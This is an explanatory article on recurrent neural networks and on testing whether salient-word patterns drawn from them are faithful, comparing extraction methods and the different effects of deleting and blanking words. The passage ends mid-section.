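# Corrupting or Removing Salient Words in Recurrent Neural Networks

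## Recurrent networks and the question a corruption test asks

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time and stores a summary of the items so far in a vector called the hidden state. During the 2010s these networks were a common choice for machine translation, speech recognition and text classification. Their workings are hard to inspect because the hidden state consists of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have therefore devised methods that mark the words that seem to drive a prediction. In a corruption test of these markings, the experimenter deletes, blanks or replaces the marked words, runs the altered sentence through the trained network and measures the change in the output, such as the probability of a class.

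The corruption test is easy to run but harder to interpret, because each word in a recurrent network affects the output through the hidden state, which combines it with the words before it.

### From a sentence to a class probability

A network computes with numbers, so it represents each word in its vocabulary as a vector, called an embedding. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes this step as a lookup. Each word is first written as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the word's position in the vocabulary. Multiplying this list by a matrix selects one column, which is the word's embedding. Training tends to give similar vectors to words with similar meanings and functions.

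Write $x_t$ for the embedding of the $t$-th word and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that word. The simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, computes

$$h_t = g(W x_t + U h_{t-1}), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

Here $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights, the same at every step, and $g$ is a function such as tanh that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. In "the dog barked", $h_1$ depends on "the" alone, $h_2$ on "dog" and $h_1$, and $h_3$ on "barked" and $h_2$. The last state therefore depends on all three words and their order, but the equation alone does not determine how much each word affects it.

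For classification, the usual design takes the state after the last word, $h_n$, and turns it into one score per class:

$$s = V h_n, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The right-hand formula is the softmax. It makes every score positive and scales the results to add up to one, so we can treat $p_k$ as the probability of class $k$. Jurafsky and Martin put a small feedforward network between $h_n$ and the softmax, and mention designs that use the average or the element-wise maximum of all the hidden states instead of the last one.

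Simple recurrent networks have trouble using information from distant words, because the hidden state tends to hold mostly local information. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The flights the airline was canceling were full", a network that predicts each next word should give "were" a high probability because "flights" is plural, but the singular "airline" is closer. One reason for the difficulty is that the same vector is used both to produce the current output and to carry information forward for later ones. Another is the "vanishing gradient" problem, in which the error signal used in training is multiplied once per word as it passes backwards and often shrinks to almost nothing.

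### Gates

Gated networks address both difficulties. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the current word and the previous state. It multiplies another vector element by element, so a value near 1 leaves a number almost unchanged and a value near 0 reduces it almost to 0. In the equations below, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which produces values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication.

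The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has two gates. In the form that Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give, it computes

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}) \\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1}) \\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh\big(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big) \\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t .
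\end{aligned}$$

The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate $\tilde h_t$, the proposed new content. When it is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current word, as if the sentence began there. The update gate $z_t$ then sets the proportions in which old state and candidate mix. Suppose one element of the old state is 0.8 and its candidate is −0.5. With an update gate of 0.1 the new value is 0.67, and the word has left hardly a trace. With a gate of 0.9 it is −0.37, and most of what stood there before is gone. (Papers differ on which way round this gate works. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), where the unit first appeared, a high value keeps the old state.)

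The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is older, dating from 1997, and has more parts. Beside the hidden state it maintains a second vector, the cell $c_t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1}) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1}) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1}) \\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1}) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).
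\end{aligned}$$

The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell is kept at each step. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new content $\tilde c_t$ enters the cell, independently of the forget gate, whereas in a GRU adding more new content always means keeping less of the old. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. A word can therefore change the cell without showing up in $h_t$ for several steps. A GRU has no output gate, so it can't hide stored information in this way.

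The original LSTM had no forget gate. A later paper added one so that the network could reset its own state, according to *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015). Greff and colleagues also tested the importance of each component by changing the standard design in one respect at a time, using about 5,400 training runs across speech recognition, handwriting recognition and music modelling. None of the eight variants significantly improved on the standard design, and the forget gate and the output activation function (the tanh in the last line above) proved the most critical components. None of these tasks was sentence classification, but the forget gate's importance is unsurprising because it controls how long information stays in memory.

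The simple network overwrites its state at every word, while the two gated designs, the GRU and the LSTM, can keep their existing state and add to it. Chung and colleagues compared the three at roughly equal numbers of parameters and found small differences on music but large ones on raw speech. On speech sequences of 8,000 samples, the average negative log-probability on test data, where lower is better, was 7.62 for the simple network, 1.26 for the LSTM and 0.88 for the GRU. The LSTM did best on shorter speech sequences.

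### Reading in both directions

Even with gates, the last hidden state tends to reflect the end of a sentence more than its beginning. A bidirectional network offsets this with a second recurrent network that reads the sentence from right to left. Each position then has two states, $h^f_t$ from the forward reading and $h^b_t$ from the backward one. Classifiers usually concatenate the final states of the two readings into one vector, $[h^f_n ; h^b_1]$, and pass it to the softmax. The first word is the most recent input to the backward half of this vector and the most distant input to the forward half. Adding the two states is a common alternative to concatenating them.

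Most language models today are transformers, in which each word can draw directly on earlier ones through attention. LSTMs and GRUs are still used in smaller systems, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) rates the LSTM a strong baseline for specialised time series with limited data. Recurrence has also returned to language modelling through state space models, whose more regular state updates allow parallel training, and through hybrids that combine recurrent layers with attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 59 model releases and found growing use of such layer-by-layer hybrids, although the best open models still retrieve individual words explicitly. Like an LSTM, a state space model combines past words into a state from which they can't be read individually, so the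 question of what a given word contributed applies to it too.

### Three claims about a phrase

A salient word is a word that some scoring method marks as important to a prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several families of such methods. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's embedding. Other methods fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, or use attention weights. Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace each word in turn and score it by the change in output, so each score is already the result of a small corruption test. An extracted pattern is a word or phrase that a method reports the network relies on for a whole class, rather than for a single prediction.

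Gupta and Schütze (2018), in *LISA*, extracted patterns of this sort from a network trained to classify relations. Given a sentence with two marked nouns, the network names the relation between them, such as cause and effect, or part and whole. The main dataset, from a 2010 shared task, has 19 relation classes, 8,000 training sentences and 2,717 test sentences. Their network has no gates. It reads in both directions, adds the two states and feeds the sum into a third recurrence,

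$$h^{bi}_t = f\big(h^f_t + h^b_t + W_{bi}\, h^{bi}_{t-1}\big),$$

whose last state goes to the softmax. From "demolition was the cause of terror" they extracted "cause of", together with the marker that opens the second noun. Other sentences yielded "damage caused", "dropped into the" and, for a person's birthplace, "born in".

The conclusion that the network recognises cause and effect by the words "cause of" combines three claims that need different evidence.

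A salient phrase such as "cause of" may correlate with the class in the data, which anyone can check without a network by counting how often sentences containing it carry the cause-effect label. A person may also find the phrase meaningful, as with "cause of", but the method was partly tuned to produce such phrases. Gupta and Schütze's procedure adds a sentence's words one at a time and records the phrase at which the probability of the class passes a threshold. They tried thresholds of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, inspected the patterns by hand and chose 0.5 because it gave the most salient and interpretable ones. That is a reasonable way to choose a setting, but it means that the readability of the resulting list is not independent evidence about the network.

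The claim that matters here is that the trained network's output would have been different if the phrase had been different. This can be true even when the other claims look weak. For the part-whole relation, the extracted patterns include "of the", which is common throughout English and which few readers would consider meaningful, yet a network's output may well depend on it when it appears between two nouns. Conversely, "cause of" might correlate with the label and seem meaningful to every reader while the network's output depends mostly on the nouns.

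Agreement between a pattern and the network's answers also does not show that the network uses the pattern. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, distilled LSTMs for sentiment analysis and question answering into lists of representative phrases. A simple rule-based classifier built from these phrases approximated the LSTM's output. This is better evidence than a count of labels because it concerns what the network does. But if a phrase usually appears alongside another cue, a rule built on the phrase will match a network that responds to the cue.

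Faithfulness is the standard term for what a corruption test tries to measure. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and uses "plausibility" for how convincing the interpretation is to people. The paper warns that conflating the two is dangerous. A plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case when the interpretation has legal consequences. Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, as Sun points out, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions. Corruption tests are among the most common proxies.

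Gupta and Schütze did not run a corruption test on their patterns, but at the end of the paper they name "corruption in the salient patterns" as interesting future work. The basic technique already existed. In *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) had compared the final hidden state of a GRU for "the black dog is running" with its state for "the dog is running" to see how much "black" mattered. It remained open whether the phrases Gupta and Schütze extracted for a class would pass such a test. Their procedure does not answer that, because it measures how the probability rises as words are added. A phrase that is decisive halfway through a sentence may be dispensable by the end if later words supply the same evidence.

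### Necessary and sufficient

A prediction can depend on a word or phrase in two ways. Suppose a trained network labels the review "The film was dull and boring" negative. A word or phrase is necessary for that prediction if removing it changes the label, and sufficient if the network still predicts negative from it alone.

A word can be sufficient for the label without being necessary, even in this one sentence. Suppose the network labels both "The film was boring" and the single word "dull" negative. Then "dull" is sufficient but not necessary. An experimenter who removed only "dull" and saw no change would be wrong to conclude that the network ignores the word, because "boring" was enough to keep the label negative. Removing both adjectives might well change the label, in which case the pair is necessary although neither word is necessary alone.

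Experiments usually measure these properties by degree. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the marked words are removed. Sufficiency is the fall when only the marked words are kept, so a small fall means they suffice. Sun treats both as specific diagnostic tests with known weaknesses. The change may make the input unlike the inputs the model normally receives, or remove useful context along with the marked words. Much also depends on how the words are removed. Deleting a word shortens the sentence by a step, blanking it keeps the position but puts zeros or a placeholder there, and replacing it puts in another word. A network might keep its prediction under one of these methods and change it under another.

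Both terms also apply to a single prediction on one sentence, whereas an extracted pattern is a claim about a class. To test "cause of" as a pattern, an experimenter has to corrupt it in many cause-effect sentences, including those where the nouns alone might be enough to predict the relation.

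## How salient word patterns are extracted from a recurrent network

Before corrupting a phrase such as "cause of", an experimenter needs a reason to choose it over the others in the sentence. Gupta and Schütze find salient phrases by recording the class probability as words are added to the sentence. Murdoch and Szlam split an LSTM's memory into one term per word. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch later developed with other co-authors, separates a phrase's own contribution to the hidden state from contributions that involve other words. None of these methods removes the phrase from the finished sentence, so they don't show whether the prediction would stay the same without it.

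### Growing prefixes

Gupta and Schütze extract salient word patterns in two stages. Layer-wise semantic accumulation, or LISA, turns a sentence of $n$ items into $n$ prefixes, from the first item alone to the whole sentence. It runs each prefix through the trained network and records the probability of the sentence's class. A second procedure, example2pattern, finds the shortest prefix for which this probability reaches 0.5 and returns its last n-gram, a run of three, five or seven neighbouring items. Once the correct class has half of the probability, none of the other 18 classes can have more, so the network would already give the right answer from that prefix.

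The items include four markers, one before and one after each of the two nouns, which the network treats as ordinary words. Gupta and Schütze also join the embedding of each item to those of its neighbours, so with a window of three items, the network receives "the", "cause" and "of" at the step for "cause". The table gives the probability of the cause-effect relation for increasingly long prefixes of "demolition was the cause of terror".

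| Last item of the prefix | Next item, already in the window | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| marker opening the first noun | demolition | 0.10 |
| demolition | marker closing the first noun | 0.25 |
| marker closing the first noun | was | 0.29 |
| was | the | 0.30 |
| the | cause | 0.35 |
| cause | of | 0.39 |
| of | marker opening the second noun | 0.77 |
| marker opening the second noun | terror | 0.98 |
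| terror | marker closing the second noun | 1.00 |
| marker closing the second noun | none | 1.00 |

The probability passes the threshold at "of", so example2pattern returns the window for that step, which contains "cause", "of" and the marker that opens the second noun. Gupta and Schütze attribute the sudden rise to "of", but by their definition of the window, "of" was already in it one step earlier, when the probability was still 0.39. The next step adds the marker and moves "of" to the middle of the window, where different weights apply to it. The marker may therefore have contributed as much to the rise as "of" did.

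Using a threshold also attributes to the last n-gram evidence that earlier words supplied. If the opening words of a sentence raised the probability to 0.49 and the next word raised it to 0.51, example2pattern would return the window around that next word. The demolition sentence is a milder case. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, adding a fixed amount to one class's score multiplies its odds, $p/(1-p)$, by a fixed factor, whatever the starting probability. The odds of cause-effect grew by a factor of 5.8 between the first prefix and "cause", by 5.2 at "of", and by about 15 at the next step, when "terror" entered the window. The step at "of" supplied the pattern, but it raised the odds slightly less than the words before it and much less than the step after it.

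This helps explain why some patterns look doubtful. "Of the", the pattern for the part-whole relation, came from a phrase about the courtyard of a castle. Since the window has three items, the missing one is presumably the marker that closes "courtyard". A courtyard is nearly always part of something, so the noun may already have raised the probability well before "of the" pushed it over the threshold. The pattern for a product and its producer, "by the", came from a phrase about cigarettes and is doubtful for the same reason. It is harder to explain why the list includes "infection results in an" for the relation in which the second noun is the cause, since "results in" normally puts the cause first.

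Longer windows don't solve the problem. Some seven-item patterns are recognisable formulas, such as "is one of the leading causes of", but others, such as "cigarettes are used by women", are nearly whole sentences that are unlikely to occur again. Each pattern comes from a single sentence, and Gupta and Schütze do not count how often the same phrase has the same effect elsewhere.

The procedure also does not account for changes in the probability after it crosses the threshold. In "person was born in location", the probability of the birthplace relation fell from 0.59 to 0.52, barely above the threshold, once more items followed "in". Gupta and Schütze chose worked examples that the network classified correctly with high scores, and shortened them to the two nouns and the words between them. The original demolition sentence continues for twelve words after "terror", so the table does not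 show how much "cause of" matters by the end of the full sentence.

### One term per word

Murdoch and Szlam start from the finished sentence instead. Their method uses the update rule of the LSTM cell, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$. For a sentence of three words, substituting the rule into itself gives

$$c_3 = f_3 \odot f_2 \odot i_1 \odot \tilde c_1 \;+\; f_3 \odot i_2 \odot \tilde c_2 \;+\; i_3 \odot \tilde c_3 .$$

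The final cell is a sum with one term per word. Each term is the content that entered the cell at that word, scaled by every forget gate that came later. In general,

$$c_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j, \qquad e_j = f_n \odot f_{n-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{j+1} \odot i_j \odot \tilde c_j .$$

The scaling can remove most of the original content. If an element of the forget gate is 0.9 at each of the next ten words, 35 per cent of the content remains, compared with 0.1 per cent if the element is 0.5.

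To get from the cell to a class, Murdoch and Szlam add the terms in reading order. Write $E_j$ for the sum of the first $j$ terms, with $E_0 = 0$, and $V_k$ for the output weights of class $k$. The exponentiated score of the class, which is the numerator of the softmax, is then a product of one factor per word:

$$e^{s_k} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} m_{k,j}, \qquad m_{k,j} = \exp\Big(V_k\big[o_n \odot (\tanh E_j - \tanh E_{j-1})\big]\Big).$$

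A factor of 1 means that the word did not change the class's score, and a factor above 1 means that it raised the score. Murdoch and Szlam also tried a simpler version that uses the change in the cell at each word, $\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1}$, and so ignores later forgetting, but it gave many false positives. When they used an LSTM to find which actors starred in the film *West Is West*, the version with forget gates gave most words of the article a factor of 1 and picked out "it stars" and the name Aqib Khan, while the simpler version's scores varied widely from word to word.

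The product is an exact identity, but it describes only one run of the network. The gates and new content at word $j$ depend on all the earlier words, and the later gates depend on word $j$. Deleting word $j$ would remove its term and also change the later gates, so $m_{k,j}$ does not predict the effect of deleting it.

The order of addition also matters, because tanh flattens as its input moves away from 0. Suppose an element of the cell starts at 0 and two words each add 1 to it. The earlier word gets $\tanh 1 - \tanh 0 = 0.76$, and the later one gets $\tanh 2 - \tanh 1 = 0.20$.

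### A classifier made of phrases

To score a phrase in a two-class problem, Murdoch and Szlam multiply the factors of its words for class 1, average the result over every occurrence of the phrase, and divide by the same average for class 2. A ratio well above 1 signals class 1, and a ratio well below 1 signals class 2. This improves on a pattern from a single sentence because a phrase has to score well on average across its occurrences. Scoring every possible phrase would take too long, so they consider only runs of words whose factors all exceed 1.1 for some class.

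They then sort the phrases by strength and use the list as a classifier. The classifier searches a new document for each phrase in order, starting with the strongest, and returns the class of the first one it finds. Strong phrases for positive restaurant reviews include "hidden gem" and "definitely come back again", while "worst customer service ever" is a strong phrase for negative ones. The list for positive film reviews also contains "the whole family", which expresses no opinion by itself.

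Murdoch and Szlam tested the rules on three datasets. The Yelp set has 560,000 training reviews and 38,000 test reviews, averaging 160 words. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank has 6,920 training sentences and 1,821 test sentences from film reviews. WikiMovies has more than 100,000 questions about films, which the network must answer from Wikipedia articles. For this task, the LSTM receives a vector for the question along with each word and predicts whether each candidate, such as a name, is the answer. The phrases for this task all end in a slot for the answer, as in "written by" followed by a name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test data.

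| | Yelp | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules from terms scaled by forget gates | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Rules from changes in the cell | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

The classifier works in nearly the same way with all three sets of rules, so comparing them mainly tests the word scores. Scores from the LSTM's own gates clearly find more useful phrases than gradients do. The forget gates help on Yelp and WikiMovies, where the texts are longer. On the short sentences of the Stanford set, the simpler scores did better by about 22 test sentences, a difference small enough to be chance.

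The gap between the LSTM and the rules is harder to interpret, because these figures measure agreement with the true labels, not with the LSTM. The two classifiers may err on the same reviews or on different ones. On Yelp, the LSTM is wrong 4.7 per cent of the time and the rules 13.5 per cent. With two classes, the rules could agree with the LSTM on as few as 81.8 per cent of reviews or as many as 91.2 per cent. On the Stanford set the range is wider, from 63.5 to 88.9 per cent.

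A naive Bayes classifier that only counts words, and uses no information from the LSTM, reaches 82.6 per cent accuracy on the Stanford set, more than any of the rules. Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, therefore treats the rules' accuracy as one piece of evidence that the scores carry useful information about the LSTM.

Murdoch and Szlam print five sentences that the LSTM labels correctly and the phrase-matching rules do not. In one, the phrase "gets the job done", which normally signals a positive review, describes "a sleepy afternoon rental". In another, "witty dialogue" occurs in a complaint about how a film treats a classic. In a third, "mess" comes at the end of a string of compliments. The LSTM's output must therefore depend on more than whether a listed phrase is present.

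### The same answers for different reasons

A better list of rules could agree with the LSTM on every test review and still misrepresent what the LSTM relies on. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can reproduce all of a model's predictions while omitting features the model uses, which can happen when other features predict the omitted ones. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then a rule list that closely imitated it without mentioning either. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier after seeing the imitation than after seeing the classifier's actual rules.

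The opposite error is also possible. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes a model that predicts arrests from criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race in the data. A rule that predicted arrest from race could imitate the model fairly well, even though the model never uses race. Similarly, rules extracted from a text network may include a phrase the network ignores and omit a word it depends on. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the same mechanism.

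Murdoch and Szlam's rules are less exposed to this objection than an arbitrary imitation, because the phrase scores come from the network's own gates. But checking the rules' answers cannot show whether the objection applies to them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that most simple models that stand in for a complex one need only match it on a finite set of examples. A stricter standard requires agreement on every possible input. The difference matters for a phrase such as "won't be back", which usually appears beside other complaints. Only a review that contains the phrase without the other complaints, or the complaints without the phrase, can show which the network responds to, and corrupting words is a way to make such reviews.

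### Separating a phrase from its context

Word scores have a further weakness when meaning depends on combination. In "used to be my favorite", the word "favorite" is positive but the whole is negative. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed contextual decomposition for such cases. The user chooses a phrase, and the method splits the hidden state and the cell at every step into two parts:

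$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t .$$

The part $\beta$ comes from the phrase alone, and $\gamma$ contains everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. The class scores at the end of the sentence split the same way, $s = V\beta_n + V\gamma_n$, where $V\beta_n$ is the phrase's score.

Computing $\beta$ takes two operations at each step. A gate is a nonlinear function of a sum, so the method has to divide its value among the inputs to that sum: the current word, the phrase part of the previous state, the remaining part, and a constant called the bias. It does so by averaging over the possible orders of addition. For two inputs to a tanh, the share of the first is

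$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh y_1 - \tanh 0\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh y_2\big].$$

With two inputs of 1, each now gets 0.48, instead of one getting 0.76 and the other 0.20. This share is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players.

The method then multiplies out the products in the cell update. Take one element and leave the biases aside. Suppose that the forget gate is 0.7, of which 0.3 comes from the phrase and 0.4 from other words, and that the old cell is 1.1, of which 0.6 comes from the phrase and 0.5 from other words. Their product is

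$$0.7 \times 1.1 = \underbrace{0.3 \times 0.6}_{0.18} + \underbrace{0.3 \times 0.5}_{0.15} + \underbrace{0.4 \times 0.6}_{0.24} + \underbrace{0.4 \times 0.5}_{0.20}.$$

Only the 0.18 goes into $\beta$. The remaining 0.59 goes into $\gamma$, even though 0.39 of it involves the phrase.

On a Yelp review, contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The other methods that Murdoch and colleagues tried scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. They also searched the Stanford set for reviews in which a passage making up one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole, and tested whether each method scored positive passages above negative ones. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), contextual decomposition reached 0.74 and gradients 0.61. Murdoch and Szlam's decomposition scored 0 because it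 gave the negative passages higher scores, which is a serious problem for any phrase list built on that decomposition, at least for reviews with mixed opinions.

Contextual decomposition can also score negation. Murdoch and colleagues subtracted the scores of the negation term and the words it negates from the score of the whole phrase, such as "isn't a bad film". The remainder clearly separated negations that turn a phrase positive from those that turn it negative, which suggests that the LSTM had learned something about negation beyond what the separate words contribute.

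These checks all compare the scores with something outside the LSTM. The sentiment labels for passages come from people, and the evidence that "favorite" is positive comes from a separate logistic regression trained on the same reviews. A method could do well on both checks and still misdescribe an LSTM that treated "favorite" in an unexpected way.

The scores other methods give "favorite" are not necessarily wrong. One method measures how much the output changes when the word's vector is set to zero. If removing "favorite" makes "used to be my favorite" less negative, a negative score correctly describes the word's effect in that sentence. Contextual decomposition instead measures what the phrase contributes apart from its context. Stricter ways to check its scores include removing words in order of rank and using arithmetic tasks where the experimenter already knows which inputs matter.

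### How much of the score belongs to the phrase

Assigning interactions to the context is a choice, and other choices give different scores. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, object that it discards relevant information. In "The boys near the car greet", the plural form of the verb depends on "boys", but the words in between determine when that information is needed. Jumelet et al. therefore attribute phrase content to the phrase even when it passes through a gate set by other words. In the numerical example, this adds the 0.24 to the phrase's part, raising it from 0.18 to 0.42.

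Jumelet and colleagues used this version to study an LSTM that predicts the next word. The network's predictions of plural verbs depended heavily on the plural subject, but its predictions of singular verbs depended much less on the singular subject. They conclude that the network treats the singular as a default built into its weights. A word can therefore agree perfectly with an output while contributing little to it.

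Saphra and Lopez (2020) point out in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up* that the two parts can add up to the network's scores and still be divided incorrectly. In their experiments, the sum matched the actual scores with an average error below one part in 100,000. But changing the words outside the phrase can alter the phrase's part, which is supposed to exclude them.

The same phrase can get different scores in different sentences, which matters more for a claim about a whole class than for a single prediction. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) trace this dependence on context to the averaging step, because the formula for the phrase's share of a tanh also contains the other input. To reduce it, they replace the ten words nearest to the phrase with samples from a language model, do this 20 times and average the results. On the Stanford set,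 this raised the correlation between an LSTM's phrase scores and human sentiment ratings from 0.47 to 0.57. Feeding the phrase to the LSTM by itself, without any decomposition, gave a correlation of 0.56.

Jin and colleagues also extracted a pattern from an LSTM that classifies relations, the kind of task that Gupta and Schütze studied. They grouped neighbouring words by their scores and kept the groups above a threshold. For the relation between siblings, this method extracted "a sister" followed by a person's name, while the original contextual decomposition failed on the same sentence. This single example shows that the extracted pattern can depend on the scoring method even when the network and the sentence are the same.

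Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) later adapted the approach to transformers in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, to find the internal components responsible for a task rather than the salient words. They used the scores to select a set of components, then tested that set by removing the influence of all the others and measuring how much of the model's original behaviour remained.

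## What deleting, blanking or replacing a word does to the hidden state

An experimenter can test whether a network depends on "cause of" by deleting the phrase, blanking it, replacing it with random or plausible words, or changing only the word order. These corruptions can give different results because the recurrence computes different hidden states in each case.

### Deletion and blanking in a simple recurrence

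Consider a network whose hidden state is a single number. At each word it halves the old state and adds the word's input:

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t .$$

With inputs 4, 2 and 1, the state is 4 after the first word, 4 after the second and 3 after the third. By the end, the network has halved the first input twice and the second once, so each word contributes 1 to the final state:

$$h_3 = 0.25 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 3 .$$

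Blanking the middle word changes the inputs to 4, 0 and 1 and the final state from 3 to 2. The word's measured effect is therefore 1, which equals its contribution to the sum. Deleting the word leaves the inputs 4 and 1. The network then halves the 4 once instead of twice, so the final state is 2 + 1 = 3 and the measured effect is 0. Deletion removes the word's contribution of 1 but raises the first word's contribution from 1 to 2.

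The same calculation works for a sentence of $n$ words. If the network keeps a share $a$ of the old state at each step, corrupting word $k$ lowers the final state by

$$\text{blanking: } a^{n-k}x_k, \qquad \text{deletion: } a^{n-k}\big[x_k-(1-a)h_{k-1}\big].$$

The extra term, $(1-a)h_{k-1}$, is the amount the old state loses during the step for word $k$. Deletion removes that step, so it subtracts the loss from the word's effect. If a comma with an input of 0 stands between the 4 and the 1, blanking it changes nothing, but deleting it raises the final state from 2 to 3.

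Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. Deleting a word shows what the network would have computed if the writer had left it out, including the effect of moving every earlier word one step closer to the end. Blanking the word keeps those distances fixed, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of the word's own content.

The difference has practical consequences in state space models, whose update has the same form as this example. Some of these models classify images by reading them as a sequence of patches, and engineers try to save computation by dropping the less informative patches. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Vision Mamba* that zeroing patches during training and dropping them afterwards gives inconsistent results. If a model drops the middle one of three patches, for example, the first patch's contribution goes through one later state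 update instead of two. They solve this by moving the unwanted patches after the others during training, so that the unwanted patches can't affect the rest.

In *Exploring Token Pruning in Vision State Space Models* (2024), Zhan, Kong and colleagues found that dropping image patches and closing the gaps reduced one such model's accuracy by over 68 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for a transformer. A gap of 5.7 per cent remained after further training. They attribute the loss to the disturbed positions, and their remedy applies the usual decay once for each missing patch, which amounts to blanking. Some of the loss may instead come from how they chose the patches, since they used a criterion designed for transformers. *Rethinking Token Reduction for State Space Models* (2024) also reports a significant drop in accuracy from removing or merging tokens in Mamba-2.8B, a language model. All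 these experiments removed many tokens at once, so they don't measure the effect of deleting a single word.

### Changes to later gates

In an LSTM or a GRU, the gates determine how much of the old state the network keeps at each step. Corrupting a word therefore changes both its own contribution and, through the gates, how much of the other words' contributions remains.

Suppose the network in the example instead keeps half of the old state when that state is above 3, and nine tenths when it is lower. The intact sentence still gives states of 4, 4 and 3. Blanking the middle word reduces the second state to 2, so the network keeps nine tenths of it, and the final state is 1.8 + 1 = 2.8. Blanking the word now lowers the final state by 0.2 instead of 1, although the word's contribution to the intact sentence is the same as before.

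Nor does a zero vector make the network skip a step. With $x_t = 0$, the LSTM equations still produce gates and new content from the previous hidden state:

$$f_t = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1}), \qquad i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1}), \qquad \tilde c_t = \tanh(U_c h_{t-1}).$$

If the output gate was almost closed at the previous word, $h_{t-1}$ is close to zero even though the cell may hold a lot of information. The forget gate is then about 0.5, and the blank step erases about half of the cell. Most implementations also add a learned constant, or bias, inside each gate, which can raise or lower the gate's value, so how much a blank word erases depends on the network.

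The effect of a change can also fade before the sentence ends. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) tested a two-layer LSTM that predicts the next word. They replaced the first part of 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* with random passages from elsewhere in the novel, then tracked how much this changed the upper layer's units while the network read the unchanged second part. In about 70 per cent of the units, the difference fell by half in less than three words. In about 13 per cent it took more than seven words, and a few units still differed considerably after 20. When the first part ended in a full stop, most units retained little of it.

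These figures come from replacing whole passages in a network that only has to predict the next word. A network trained to classify whole sentences probably preserves more information from early words. Still, a small effect from corrupting an early word could mean either that the network never responded to it or that the response had faded by the last step.

### Effects on both readings

In a bidirectional network, corrupting a word changes the forward states from that word to the end of the sentence and the backward states from that word to the beginning. If the classifier joins the final forward and backward states, both halves of its input change, but not necessarily by the same amount.

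Suppose a backward reading applies the same halving rule to the inputs 4, 2 and 1. It starts with the 1, so its states are 1, 2.5 and 5.25. Blanking the middle word lowers the final state to 4.25, the same drop of 1 as in the forward reading. Deleting it lowers the final state to 4.5, a drop of 0.75, whereas deleting it in the forward reading leaves the final state unchanged. The backward reading has accumulated less by the time it reaches the middle word, so deleting the word prevents less decay. The result of a deletion test therefore also depends on how the classifier weighs the two readings.

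Gupta and Schütze's network spreads the change further because its third recurrence uses the sum of the forward and backward states at every step. If the network pairs these states by position, corrupting one word changes every sum. The backward state changes at positions before the word, the forward state changes at positions after it, and both change at the word itself.

### Words in overlapping windows

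In the same network, a word is also hard to remove completely because the input windows overlap. With a window of three items, each word enters the network three times: on the right of one window, in the middle of the next and on the left of the one after. Blanking the whole input at the word's own step removes only one of the three copies, as the table shows for "cause" in "was the cause of".

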